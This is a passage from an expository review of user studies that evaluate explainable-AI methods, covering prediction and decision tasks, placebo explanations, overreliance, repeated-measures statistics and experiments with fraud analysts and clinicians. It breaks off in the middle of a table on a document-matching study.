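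Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided practice effects by putting each participant in only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five training images and then predicted the model's output on seven new ones. Depending on the condition, the training images came with a heat map from one of six popular methods, a placebo heat map computed from the image without using the model, or no explanation. The test images had no heat maps, but participants could look back at the training examples, so they had less to remember.

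There were three sets of images. In one, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. In another, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that lay participants could not tell apart. The last set showed kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. Colin and colleagues balanced the wolves and the foxes so that the model was right about half of the images. They did not balance the leaves, because participants had no botanical knowledge to fall back on. Averaging accuracy over the three rounds gives these figures for three of the six methods:

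| Condition | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative heat map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Three methods, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, helped significantly with the wolves, and three, including SmoothGrad and Saliency, helped with the leaves. None helped with the foxes. Uninformative heat maps did not produce these gains, so the methods did not help merely by making people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is thin, because the placebo group scored slightly lower than the group without explanations on two sets of images and slightly higher on the third.

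Colin and colleagues suggest that the heat maps failed on the foxes because a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A highlighted patch of snow is enough for people to work out that the model relies on the background, but a highlighted ear doesn't show whether the model responds to the ear's width or its point. They also found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in both classes, which supports this explanation. But the study used only three sets of images, which also differed in other ways, so the explanation is plausible rather than established. A standard computed measure of faithfulness did not predict which heat maps would help.

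### Two invented animals

Schuessler and colleagues invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky's legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. The researchers can vary the colour, the background, the shape of the blocks and the posture separately, and can make any of these a clue to which animal is shown. Participants have no prior opinions about the animals and learn to tell them apart within minutes.

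*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used a model trained on images in which colour partly indicated which animal was shown. The researchers considered forward simulation too hard for lay participants, citing low scores in an earlier study, and instead asked them whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. To find the right answers, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and checked whether the output flipped. It did so in 42% of cases when they moved the legs, 7% when they changed the colour, 4% for the block shape and 3% for the background. They counted the background as irrelevant because changing it did not push the output in a consistent direction.

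The baseline was unusually strong. Participants in this condition saw 50 images in five columns, sorted by how confidently the model had classified them as Peeky or Stretchy. Creating this display required only the model's outputs. A second group saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed until the model's output flipped. A third saw "concepts", sets of images with highlighted regions that had activated the same part of the network.

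After exclusions, 192 of the 240 participants remained. They judged 80.8% of the attributes correctly with the plain grid, 84.5% with the counterfactual images and 32.2% with the concepts. Guessing would have given 50%. The difference between the grid and the counterfactual images was not significant. Explaining a model with examples also shows people more of its behaviour, so a baseline needs to let them learn from the outputs to the same extent.

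The two methods did help with different attributes. With counterfactual images, 82% of participants recognised the role of colour, compared with 59% with the grid. But the counterfactual images also changed the background slightly, and some participants took this to mean that the background mattered. Only 79% correctly called it irrelevant, compared with 96% of those who saw the grid. Many people who saw the concepts expected the highlighting to pick out a relevant feature such as the legs, but it often covered the whole animal.

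### Explanations that are partly wrong

All of these studies compared different methods, whose explanations vary in appearance and complexity as well as in correctness. Baer and colleagues' experiment with artificial time series varied only correctness. Participants saw wavy lines. In each line, the researchers had hidden either a peak, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map marked the part that supposedly determined the AI's output. To make the map 85%, 70% or 55% correct, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only that share of the relevant stretch.

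Participants first practised on 20 lines and learned the AI's output after each prediction. They then predicted its output for 20 more lines without feedback. The heat map stayed on the screen during the test, but it didn't reveal the AI's output because it showed only where to look, not whether the shape there was a peak or a valley.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average prediction accuracy |
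|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and it also fell significantly between 85% and 70%. The researchers detected no drop between 70% and 55% and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. Accuracy at 70% was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little further to fall. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data were compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. This comparison matters in practice because Baer and colleagues think differences of this size between real explanation methods are plausible.

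The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others stayed near chance. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. Self-rated understanding fell less sharply, with 59% of participants agreeing that they understood how the AI worked when the heat maps were fully correct and 37% when they were least correct.

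Every participant had a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct explanation is better or worse than none. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so people who learned to predict it also learned the true classes. The results therefore don't show whether correct explanations help people foresee a model's errors.

### What good predictions are worth

Prediction matters in its own right to people whose job is to anticipate a model's behavior. An engineer who learns that a model responds to snow can foresee where it will fail and decide not to use it there. Most users, however, already have the output and don't need to predict it. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on the screen has to judge whether the diagnosis is right.

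Baer and colleagues regard prediction as a minimum requirement because they think explanations that don't help people predict a model in a simple, controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is convincing when a good decision depends on knowing how the model works, but less so when users can check a reason for themselves. For example, an explanation that points to a hairline fracture may help a doctor confirm a diagnosis even if it doesn't help the doctor predict the model's next output.

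People can also predict a model's output well while understanding little about how it works. Of the 23 people who did best with fully correct heat maps, only 12 could name the peaks and valleys that determined the output. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Some may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, while others may have learned to use the heat map without learning how the AI decided. Even understanding a model does not necessarily help people make better decisions with it. Buçinca and colleagues also found that results from prediction tasks did not predict how well people performed when they made the decisions themselves.

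## Measuring decisions made with AI advice

In a decision task, the participant sees a case, usually gets advice from an AI, and makes the final decision, which the researcher scores against the truth. This is closer to real use than rating or prediction tasks. But the explanation's effect is hard to isolate because the explanation normally arrives with the advice, and the advice alone can change people's decisions a great deal.

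### Separating the explanation from the advice

As in the invented X-ray study, a researcher needs three conditions to isolate the effect of an explanation: the person alone, the person with AI advice, and the person with the same advice plus the explanation. The researcher should also report the AI's accuracy on the same cases without a person, which requires no extra participants and shows whether people improve on the AI.

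In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) ran all three conditions with 300 people recruited online. Half of them read descriptions of criminal defendants and judged whether each had reoffended within two years. The other half read census records and judged whether each person had a high income. Each participant made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The explanations were short rules listing the features that were enough to determine the AI's prediction.

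On the census records, people given advice and an explanation were significantly more accurate than people working alone (p < 0.001), but so were people given only advice (p < 0.01). The two groups with advice did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the advice-only group, it would have been reasonable but wrong to conclude that the explanations had improved decisions.

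In the task about defendants, neither the advice nor the explanations made a significant difference. The AI was right about 69% of the time and people working alone about 64%, so always following the advice would have gained them only about 5 percentage points. Across the two tasks, only 14 of the 200 participants who received advice were more accurate than the AI on the cases they saw, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations.

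Alufaisan and colleagues deny that their experiment was too small to find a relevant effect. They chose a sample of 50 people per group for each task to detect a medium-sized effect. But Haag found an average gain of only 0.09 standard deviations from adding an explanation to advice, and by the usual formula a simple comparison would need about 1,900 people per condition to detect that reliably. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a small one. The explanations also did not noticeably lengthen response times, so many participants may hardly have read them.

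### When following the AI is enough

An explanation can raise accuracy above the advice-only condition without teaching people anything. This is most likely when the AI is much better at the task than the participants, because anything that makes them follow its advice more often will improve their scores.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had written the fakes. A simple word-counting model classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

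| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heat map of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The AI alone) | 87.0% |

Heat maps added 10.6 points over the AI's verdict alone, but that gain may not depend entirely on which words were highlighted. Lai and Tan also tested a placebo that highlighted the same number of words at random. Participants agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews with the real heat map and 73.4% with the random one, both significantly more often than with the verdict alone.

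Much of the gain could come from agreement alone. Someone who followed the AI on 78.7% of the reviews, without any sense of when it is right, would be correct 71.2% of the time, by following good advice (0.787 × 0.87) or rejecting bad advice (0.213 × 0.13). The real participants scored only slightly higher, at 72.5%. The same calculation for random highlighting gives about 67%, so roughly half of the 10.6-point gain might have come from highlighting that carried no information.

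Lai and Tan take the remaining gap between real and random heat maps as a sign that people got something useful from the real ones. That may be true, but participants with the real heat map did not follow correct advice significantly more often than incorrect advice, while those with the random heat map did. Telling participants, falsely, that the AI was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance on a choice between two answers, also made them significantly more accurate than showing the verdict alone.

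Lai and Tan also tested the explanations without showing the AI's verdict. Highlighting words produced a small but statistically significant improvement, while showing similar reviews did not. Some of this gain probably came from three training examples, one of which was a fake review full of the word "my". One participant reported looking for reviews with the most "My's" and "I's".

Random highlighting doesn't always make people more likely to follow the AI. In the Eurovision experiment described earlier, bogus explanations made fewer people follow it. Researchers have to measure the placebo effect for each task because its size and even its direction can vary. Another precaution is to choose a task on which the AI and the participants are about equally accurate, as Bansal and colleagues later did, so that following the AI more often doesn't automatically improve accuracy.

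### The same explanations in three kinds of study

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the easier methods described in the last two sections predict the results of a decision task. They used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the photographs, participants saw an explanation showing four other plates that the AI considered similar, and for the other half they saw a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake. For example, when the photograph showed churros with chocolate, the four similar plates were of sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

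In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from the photograph, the true fat content and the explanation. They predicted 64% of the answers correctly with either kind of explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar plates and found those explanations less demanding.

In the second experiment, a different group of 102 people judged the fat content themselves. The 18 who worked alone were 46% accurate, the 19 who saw the AI's recommendation were 68% accurate, and the 65 who saw the recommendation with explanations were 74% accurate. Adding explanations to the recommendation raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, but people who saw them were still no more accurate than the AI alone.

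| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred after the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred after the decision task | 37% | 63% |

The preferences reversed when people made decisions. They preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients and found it more helpful, but they were significantly worse at catching its mistakes. A researcher relying on the prediction scores would have missed this difference, and one relying on the ratings from the decision task would have chosen the worse explanation for catching errors.

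Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the reason is effort. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but someone making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. They suspect that participants found the ingredient lists tiring to check and relied on the recommendation instead. Participants may also have assumed that the AI whose explanations took more effort was more competent. The experiment did not test this account directly.

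A third study partly supports it. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates and ten found them easier to understand, which is closer to the results of the prediction task than to those of the decision task. Talking through each explanation may have forced them to engage with it. If so, thinking aloud changes people's behaviour, and a researcher who wants to know what people are thinking should ask a separate group. But these participants also differed from a hundred online workers in many other ways.

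The claim that prediction tasks don't forecast decisions needs qualifying, because the two kinds of explanation tied on prediction accuracy and also showed no significant difference in overall decision accuracy. The disagreement appears in participants' preferences and in the decisions they made when the AI was wrong. The experiments covered only two kinds of explanation and one task, so they show that prediction tasks and preference ratings can mislead, but not how often.

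### Why results must be split by whether the AI was right

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Overall accuracy combines both errors, so it can stay the same when an explanation reduces one and increases the other.

In an invented example, people judge 100 cases with advice from an AI that is right in 75 of them.

| | Correct answers without explanations | Correct answers with explanations |
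|---|---|---|
| AI right (75 cases) | 60 (80%) | 63 (84%) |
| AI wrong (25 cases) | 15 (60%) | 12 (48%) |
| All 100 cases | 75 | 75 |

The explanations make people more willing to accept the AI's advice. As a result, people gain three correct answers where the AI is right and lose three where it is wrong. A researcher who reported only the total number of correct answers would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

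The overall change in accuracy also depends on how often the AI errs. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the change in this example is 4*a* − 12(1 − *a*) percentage points. The explanations would raise accuracy by 3.2 points with an AI that is right 95% of the time, but lower it by 4 points with one that is right half the time. Researchers often include more AI errors in an experiment than users would meet in practice, because otherwise they would have too few to analyse. The overall accuracy in such an experiment is then a poor measure of the benefit in use, but readers can calculate that benefit from the two separate figures.

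The results of the food experiment resembled the invented example. When the AI's advice was right, people scored 3 points higher with the ingredient lists than with the similar plates (not a significant difference), but when it was wrong, they scored 15 points lower. Because the AI was right three times out of four, they scored only about 1.5 points lower overall with the ingredient lists.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right can show where a type of explanation is useful. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps over images. When participants had to judge the image, any benefits usually came only when the AI was right. When the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting a bias, any benefits usually came only when the AI was wrong.

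A person who answers wrongly after wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so the error is not always overreliance. The person-alone condition shows how often people get those cases wrong without advice. Alternatively, the researcher can ask for an answer before showing the advice and count how often people switch. But asking first changes how people use the advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who had to decide first were much more accurate than those who saw the advice immediately.

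### Order and learning

During an experiment, participants get better at the task, get tired, and form an opinion of the AI from its first few answers. If participants in one condition see the AI's mistakes early and those in another see them late, this difference alone could affect how much they rely on the AI. Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who saw the AI do well at first came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw early errors underestimated it.

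Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested this on 713 people in two experiments, reported in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (AAAI 2026). Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked a face an AI had detected. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could choose when it would be wrong.

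In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 boxes, of which 60% were correct. All groups saw the same images, but the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The average accuracy of their corrections was 76%, 76% and 75%, respectively. Order had its clearest effect on wrong boxes in difficult images. There, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

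In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the AI had been updated in between. In the first session, the AI's boxes were correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. The AI's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on people's agreement with it in the second. The order did not change how accurate or trustworthy people considered the AI in either experiment.

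These results are reassuring for the task Pesenti and colleagues had in mind, in which people correct an AI's explanations so that developers can improve it. They are less informative about advice, because a participant looking at a blurred face can judge the box directly, whereas someone judging a hotel review has little to go on except an impression of the AI's reliability. First impressions could matter more in the second case, as they did for Nourani and colleagues, whose participants also made their own decisions.

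The precautions take little effort. Researchers can put the cases in a new random order for each participant, so that the AI's errors don't come early more often in one condition than in another, and they can give practice cases before the scored ones. Buçinca and colleagues fixed the AI's errors at the same six positions for everyone and randomised which photographs filled them. This keeps the conditions comparable, but the result then applies to one particular pattern of errors. Researchers can also include each case's position in the statistical analysis to check whether accuracy changes with practice.

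### Many answers from the same people

Most decision experiments collect many answers from each participant, and these answers are not independent. For example, someone who knows a lot about food will do well on most questions about it. Twenty-four answers from one person are therefore weaker evidence about an experimental condition than one answer each from 24 people, and a statistical test that treats them as equivalent will find significant differences too easily.

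For groups of people who each give *m* answers, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. Even a small correlation matters. With 24 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.15, so 2,000 answers are worth only about 930 independent ones.

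In the food experiment, for example, the 84 people who received advice gave 2,016 answers. The test that found a significant benefit of explanations (p = 0.02) appears to have treated every answer as independent, since it reports 2,014 degrees of freedom. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, the p-value would be about 0.13. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and report that the main results were again significant. This makes a fluke less likely, but the repeat analyses could contain the same error. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation is not affected, because that test treated each person as one observation.

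The simplest way to account for repeated decisions by the same person is to calculate one score per person and compare the scores, but this ignores differences between cases. If an explanation reveals the answer to one difficult photograph, everyone in that condition does better on it, and the benefit may disappear with a new set of photographs. A mixed-effects model accounts for variation among both people and cases.

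### A worked example with 14,789 decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 study that used such a model. Participants read short texts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The human texts were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and the AI texts were GPT-5.4 rewrites of such posts. The explanations were lists of hints, such as "Look for conversational filler phrases", with no verdict.

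Shu and colleagues wanted to train a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read explanations by existing models. They used these decisions to train a small network to predict how a reader would answer after seeing a given text and explanation. They then trained Qwen 3.6, rewarding it for explanations that the network predicted would lead to correct answers. In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new texts, in one of seven conditions.

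The analysis models the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, and positive values to more than 50%. For person *i* and text *j*,

log-odds = β₀ + β(condition) + β(AI) × *y* + δ(condition) × *y* + β(trial) × *t* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

Here *y* is 1 if an AI wrote the text and 0 if a person did, and *t* is the trial number minus the average trial number. The term δ lets the effect of a condition differ between AI and human texts, so the model includes the split by type of case. The last two terms account for the repeated answers. *u*ᵢ is higher for people who are good at the task, and *v*ⱼ is higher for texts that are easy to classify. In the model, each set of values follows a normal distribution centered on zero, with a spread estimated from the data.

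In the reference condition, people saw the specially trained explanations, and β₀ is 0.693. Converted from log-odds, this is a 66.7% chance that an average person classifies an average human text correctly. The coefficient for AI texts is −0.255, which lowers the total to 0.438, or 60.8%. For people who saw only the text, an AI text has two more terms, −0.493 for the condition and −0.131 for the interaction, which bring the total to −0.186, or 45.4%.

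| Explanations | Human texts | AI texts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| From the untrained model | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| From the untrained model, shown helpful and misleading examples | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Trained to match people's preferences | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained to improve the model's own accuracy | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Trained on decisions by a simulated reader | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
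| Trained on people's decisions | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

The untrained model's explanations seem to have helped with human texts and hurt with AI texts, so their overall effect was close to zero, although the loss on AI texts was within the margin of error. They probably had these effects because they mostly pointed to signs of human authorship, such as slang and emotion, whoever had written the text. After the model was trained on people's decisions, 81.4% of its explanations for AI texts pointed to signs of AI authorship, compared with fewer than 40% in each of the other conditions.

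The explanations trained on preferences give further reason to distrust ratings. Readers preferred them to explanations from existing models in 62.2% of choices, but these explanations raised accuracy only to 54.0%. Practice made no significant difference, with an estimated effect of 0.002 log-odds per trial, or about one percentage point after 20 trials.

The mixed model changed little here. The raw accuracies are within 0.2 percentage points of the modelled ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the best condition, 62.2% to 65.3%, is about as wide as it would be if all its answers were independent. People and texts evidently differed less than one might expect, but the researchers could only learn this by fitting the model. The model assumes that a condition helps equally with every text of the same type. If the benefit varies from text to text, the intervals are too narrow for conclusions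 about new texts.

A more serious problem, raised at the beginning of this section, is that none of the seven conditions showed people a plain verdict. An explanation that lists only signs of AI authorship strongly implies the answer, so the training may have taught the model to pass on its verdict as an explanation. One of the trained models could classify 85.6% of the texts correctly, and telling people its answer might well have raised their accuracy above 63.8%. The experiment shows that the new explanations lead to better decisions than the others, but it can't separate the value of the reasons from the value of the implied advice.

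The conditions also did not all run on the website at the same time, and their sizes ranged from 38 to 350 people, so different kinds of visitors may have ended up in different conditions. A second experiment makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. In it, 480 people judged whether a Democrat or a Republican had given a speech in Congress. Their accuracy was 50.7% without explanations and 61.7% with explanations trained in the same way.

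### Explanations across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. There were more effect sizes than experiments because many experiments had several conditions or measures. The analysis used a multilevel model because effect sizes from the same experiment are related, just as answers from the same person are.

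On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Complementary performance, in which the pair beats both the person and the AI, was therefore not the norm. It tended to occur where people alone outperformed the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

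Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in the 142 effect sizes with explanations and 0.65 in the 228 without. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, the loss was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide a task between the person and the AI.

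This comparison is mostly between different experiments, which weakens it. The experiments with explanations may have used harder tasks or different participants, and the explanations ranged from heat maps to written reasons. Haag's more direct comparison, of advice with and without an explanation, also found very little difference. The two analyses have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

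The same three researchers have since published an analysis of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents search for the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested. The baseline is also the person alone, so if the systems that gave explanations also tended to give better advice, the difference could appear even if nobody read the explanations.

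## Domain experts or lay participants

Most of the decision experiments described so far used lay participants, often recruited online. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of these, 152 studied lay users alone, and only 23 included domain experts. Yet many explanations are intended for doctors, judges or analysts, whose knowledge can make an explanation redundant or its mistakes obvious, and who work under pressures that an online task lacks.

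A researcher can combine people and tasks in four main ways:

| Design | What carries over to real use | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the real task | The experts' knowledge and habits, and the usual mix of cases | Results for other workplaces, because few experts take part |
| Experts on a shortened task | Professional knowledge, and how experts weigh advice against it | Time pressure, consequences, the chance to gather more information |
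| Lay people on a simplified task | General problems, such as distracting or confusing explanations | Anything that depends on professional knowledge |
| Lay people trained on a new task | How explanations help beginners learn | Effects on people with years of practice |

### Fraud analysts doing their own job

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied three professional analysts who review online purchases for credit card fraud. A model gives every purchase a risk score, and the analysts decide the cases it is uncertain about. A shop loses money when it accepts a stolen card or turns away an honest customer.

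The analysts reviewed 200 purchases with only the usual data, such as addresses and payment history, and another 200 with the model's score as well. They then reviewed 300 purchases with each of three kinds of explanation, produced by LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features that had changed the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

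The analysts were faster but less accurate with the score than without it. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. When the analysts could see the score, they still judged more than three-quarters of the purchases legitimate, perhaps because they expected fraud to be rare.

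In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the actual rate. The analysts could also pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In each condition, they reviewed 500 purchases they had not seen before. One placebo condition listed random features, and another listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the purchase.

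The team also replaced accuracy with a measure of money. With a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every purchase would be 85% accurate without catching any fraud. The new measure is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

revenue lost = (0.8 × value of honest purchases blocked + 3 × value of fraud let through) / (4 × value of all honest purchases)

An honest $100 purchase counts as $400 because the team expected the customer to spend another $300 later. Blocking it costs $80, from a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 in later purchases. Letting a fraudulent $100 purchase through costs $300, partly because it attracts more fraud. These weights are rough estimates based on the shop's data and the analysts' advice.

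| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Average time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
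| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the second experiment, the score significantly raised accuracy but hardly changed the revenue lost. The analysts blocked fewer honest purchases but caught no more fraud, and missing a fraud costs more than blocking an honest purchase. They also saved 28 seconds per purchase on average. About 22 of those seconds came from passing fewer purchases to senior colleagues, because the researchers added ten minutes for each purchase passed on.

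None of the three explanation methods significantly improved accuracy or revenue over the score alone, and two of them significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts still felt more confident with explanations, and were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score. They also noticed that something was wrong with the placebo explanations, and rated the information as worse than when they had only the purchase data, but their decisions were about as good with placebos as with real explanations.

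The analysts worked first with the data, then with the score and finally with explanations. Practice should have made them faster, so the slowdown with explanations is convincing. But practice may also explain some of the score's benefit. Among the explanations, SHAP came first and the placebos last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

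The experiment also can't rule out that explanations made the analysts worse at catching fraud. They caught 49% of it with the score and 38% to 41% with explanations. But only about 75 of 500 purchases were fraudulent, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

The score lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first study but raised it by almost 6 in the second, which had a more realistic design. The result for explanations changed less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that the first study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score was not significant. Neither experiment therefore established that explanations made these analysts more accurate. Because the second experiment changed the fraud rate, the available choices and the number of purchases at once, it can't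 show which change affected the results.

### Doctors with written cases

An experiment on live diagnoses could harm patients, so medical researchers often give clinicians vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used vignettes of people in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

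The researchers assigned the clinicians at random. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Everyone also judged two vignettes without AI to provide a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). Some predictions came from standard models and others from systematically biased ones.

Jabbour and colleagues found that the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they had a standard model with explanations. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions, so it doesn't measure what the explanations added. In the same study, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

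According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a warning, and the clinicians knew enough medicine to recognise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. They may not have looked at the highlighting, or understood that it showed what the model had relied on.

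In the 2026 radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a plain diagnosis. Unlike in the earlier study, the participants were specialists in reading images, the explanations were written reasons instead of highlighted images, and the AI made its own mistakes instead of following a built-in bias. Any of these differences could be why explanations seemed to help in this experiment but not in the earlier one.

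Vignettes test whether clinicians can combine an explanation with what they know. But a doctor can't examine a vignette or order another scan, and no patient is harmed if the diagnosis is wrong. A short set of cases can also leave out the ones in which explanations do harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, to keep it short. As with the hotel reviews, accuracy could have risen just because people agreed with the AI more often. The researchers acknowledge that including wrong advice could have changed the results.

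Experts also make placebos harder to design, because they can recognise nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to test whether clinicians blindly accept explanations. In ten cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then after seeing the AI's suggested dose, and finally after also seeing a faulty explanation. The researchers had created the faulty explanations by shuffling the features and their supposed contributions, and did not tell the clinicians. Experts had first checked that none of these explanations described a rare but plausible patient. A drawback is that clinicians give two answers before they see the explanation, so they may be reluctant to change their minds.

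### Stand-ins for peer reviewers

The fraud analysts had to take time away from their daily work, one of many logistical problems that Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* Chen, Talwalkar and their colleagues therefore began their next project, on peer review, with lay participants and a simplified task they had designed with a peer-review expert.

Senior reviewers at a scientific conference have to find suitable reviewers for each submitted paper. A model helps by scoring how similar each candidate's past papers are to the submission. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the papers with news stories. Its 271 participants read a summary and had three minutes to choose which of three articles it summarised. They also saw the model's similarity score for each article.

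Each participant answered four easy and twelve hard questions. In the hard ones, the three articles were about the same topic and differed only in details. The article with the highest score was the correct answer a third of the time, no better than guessing. The groups differed in what the program highlighted in the articles.

| Highlighted text | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
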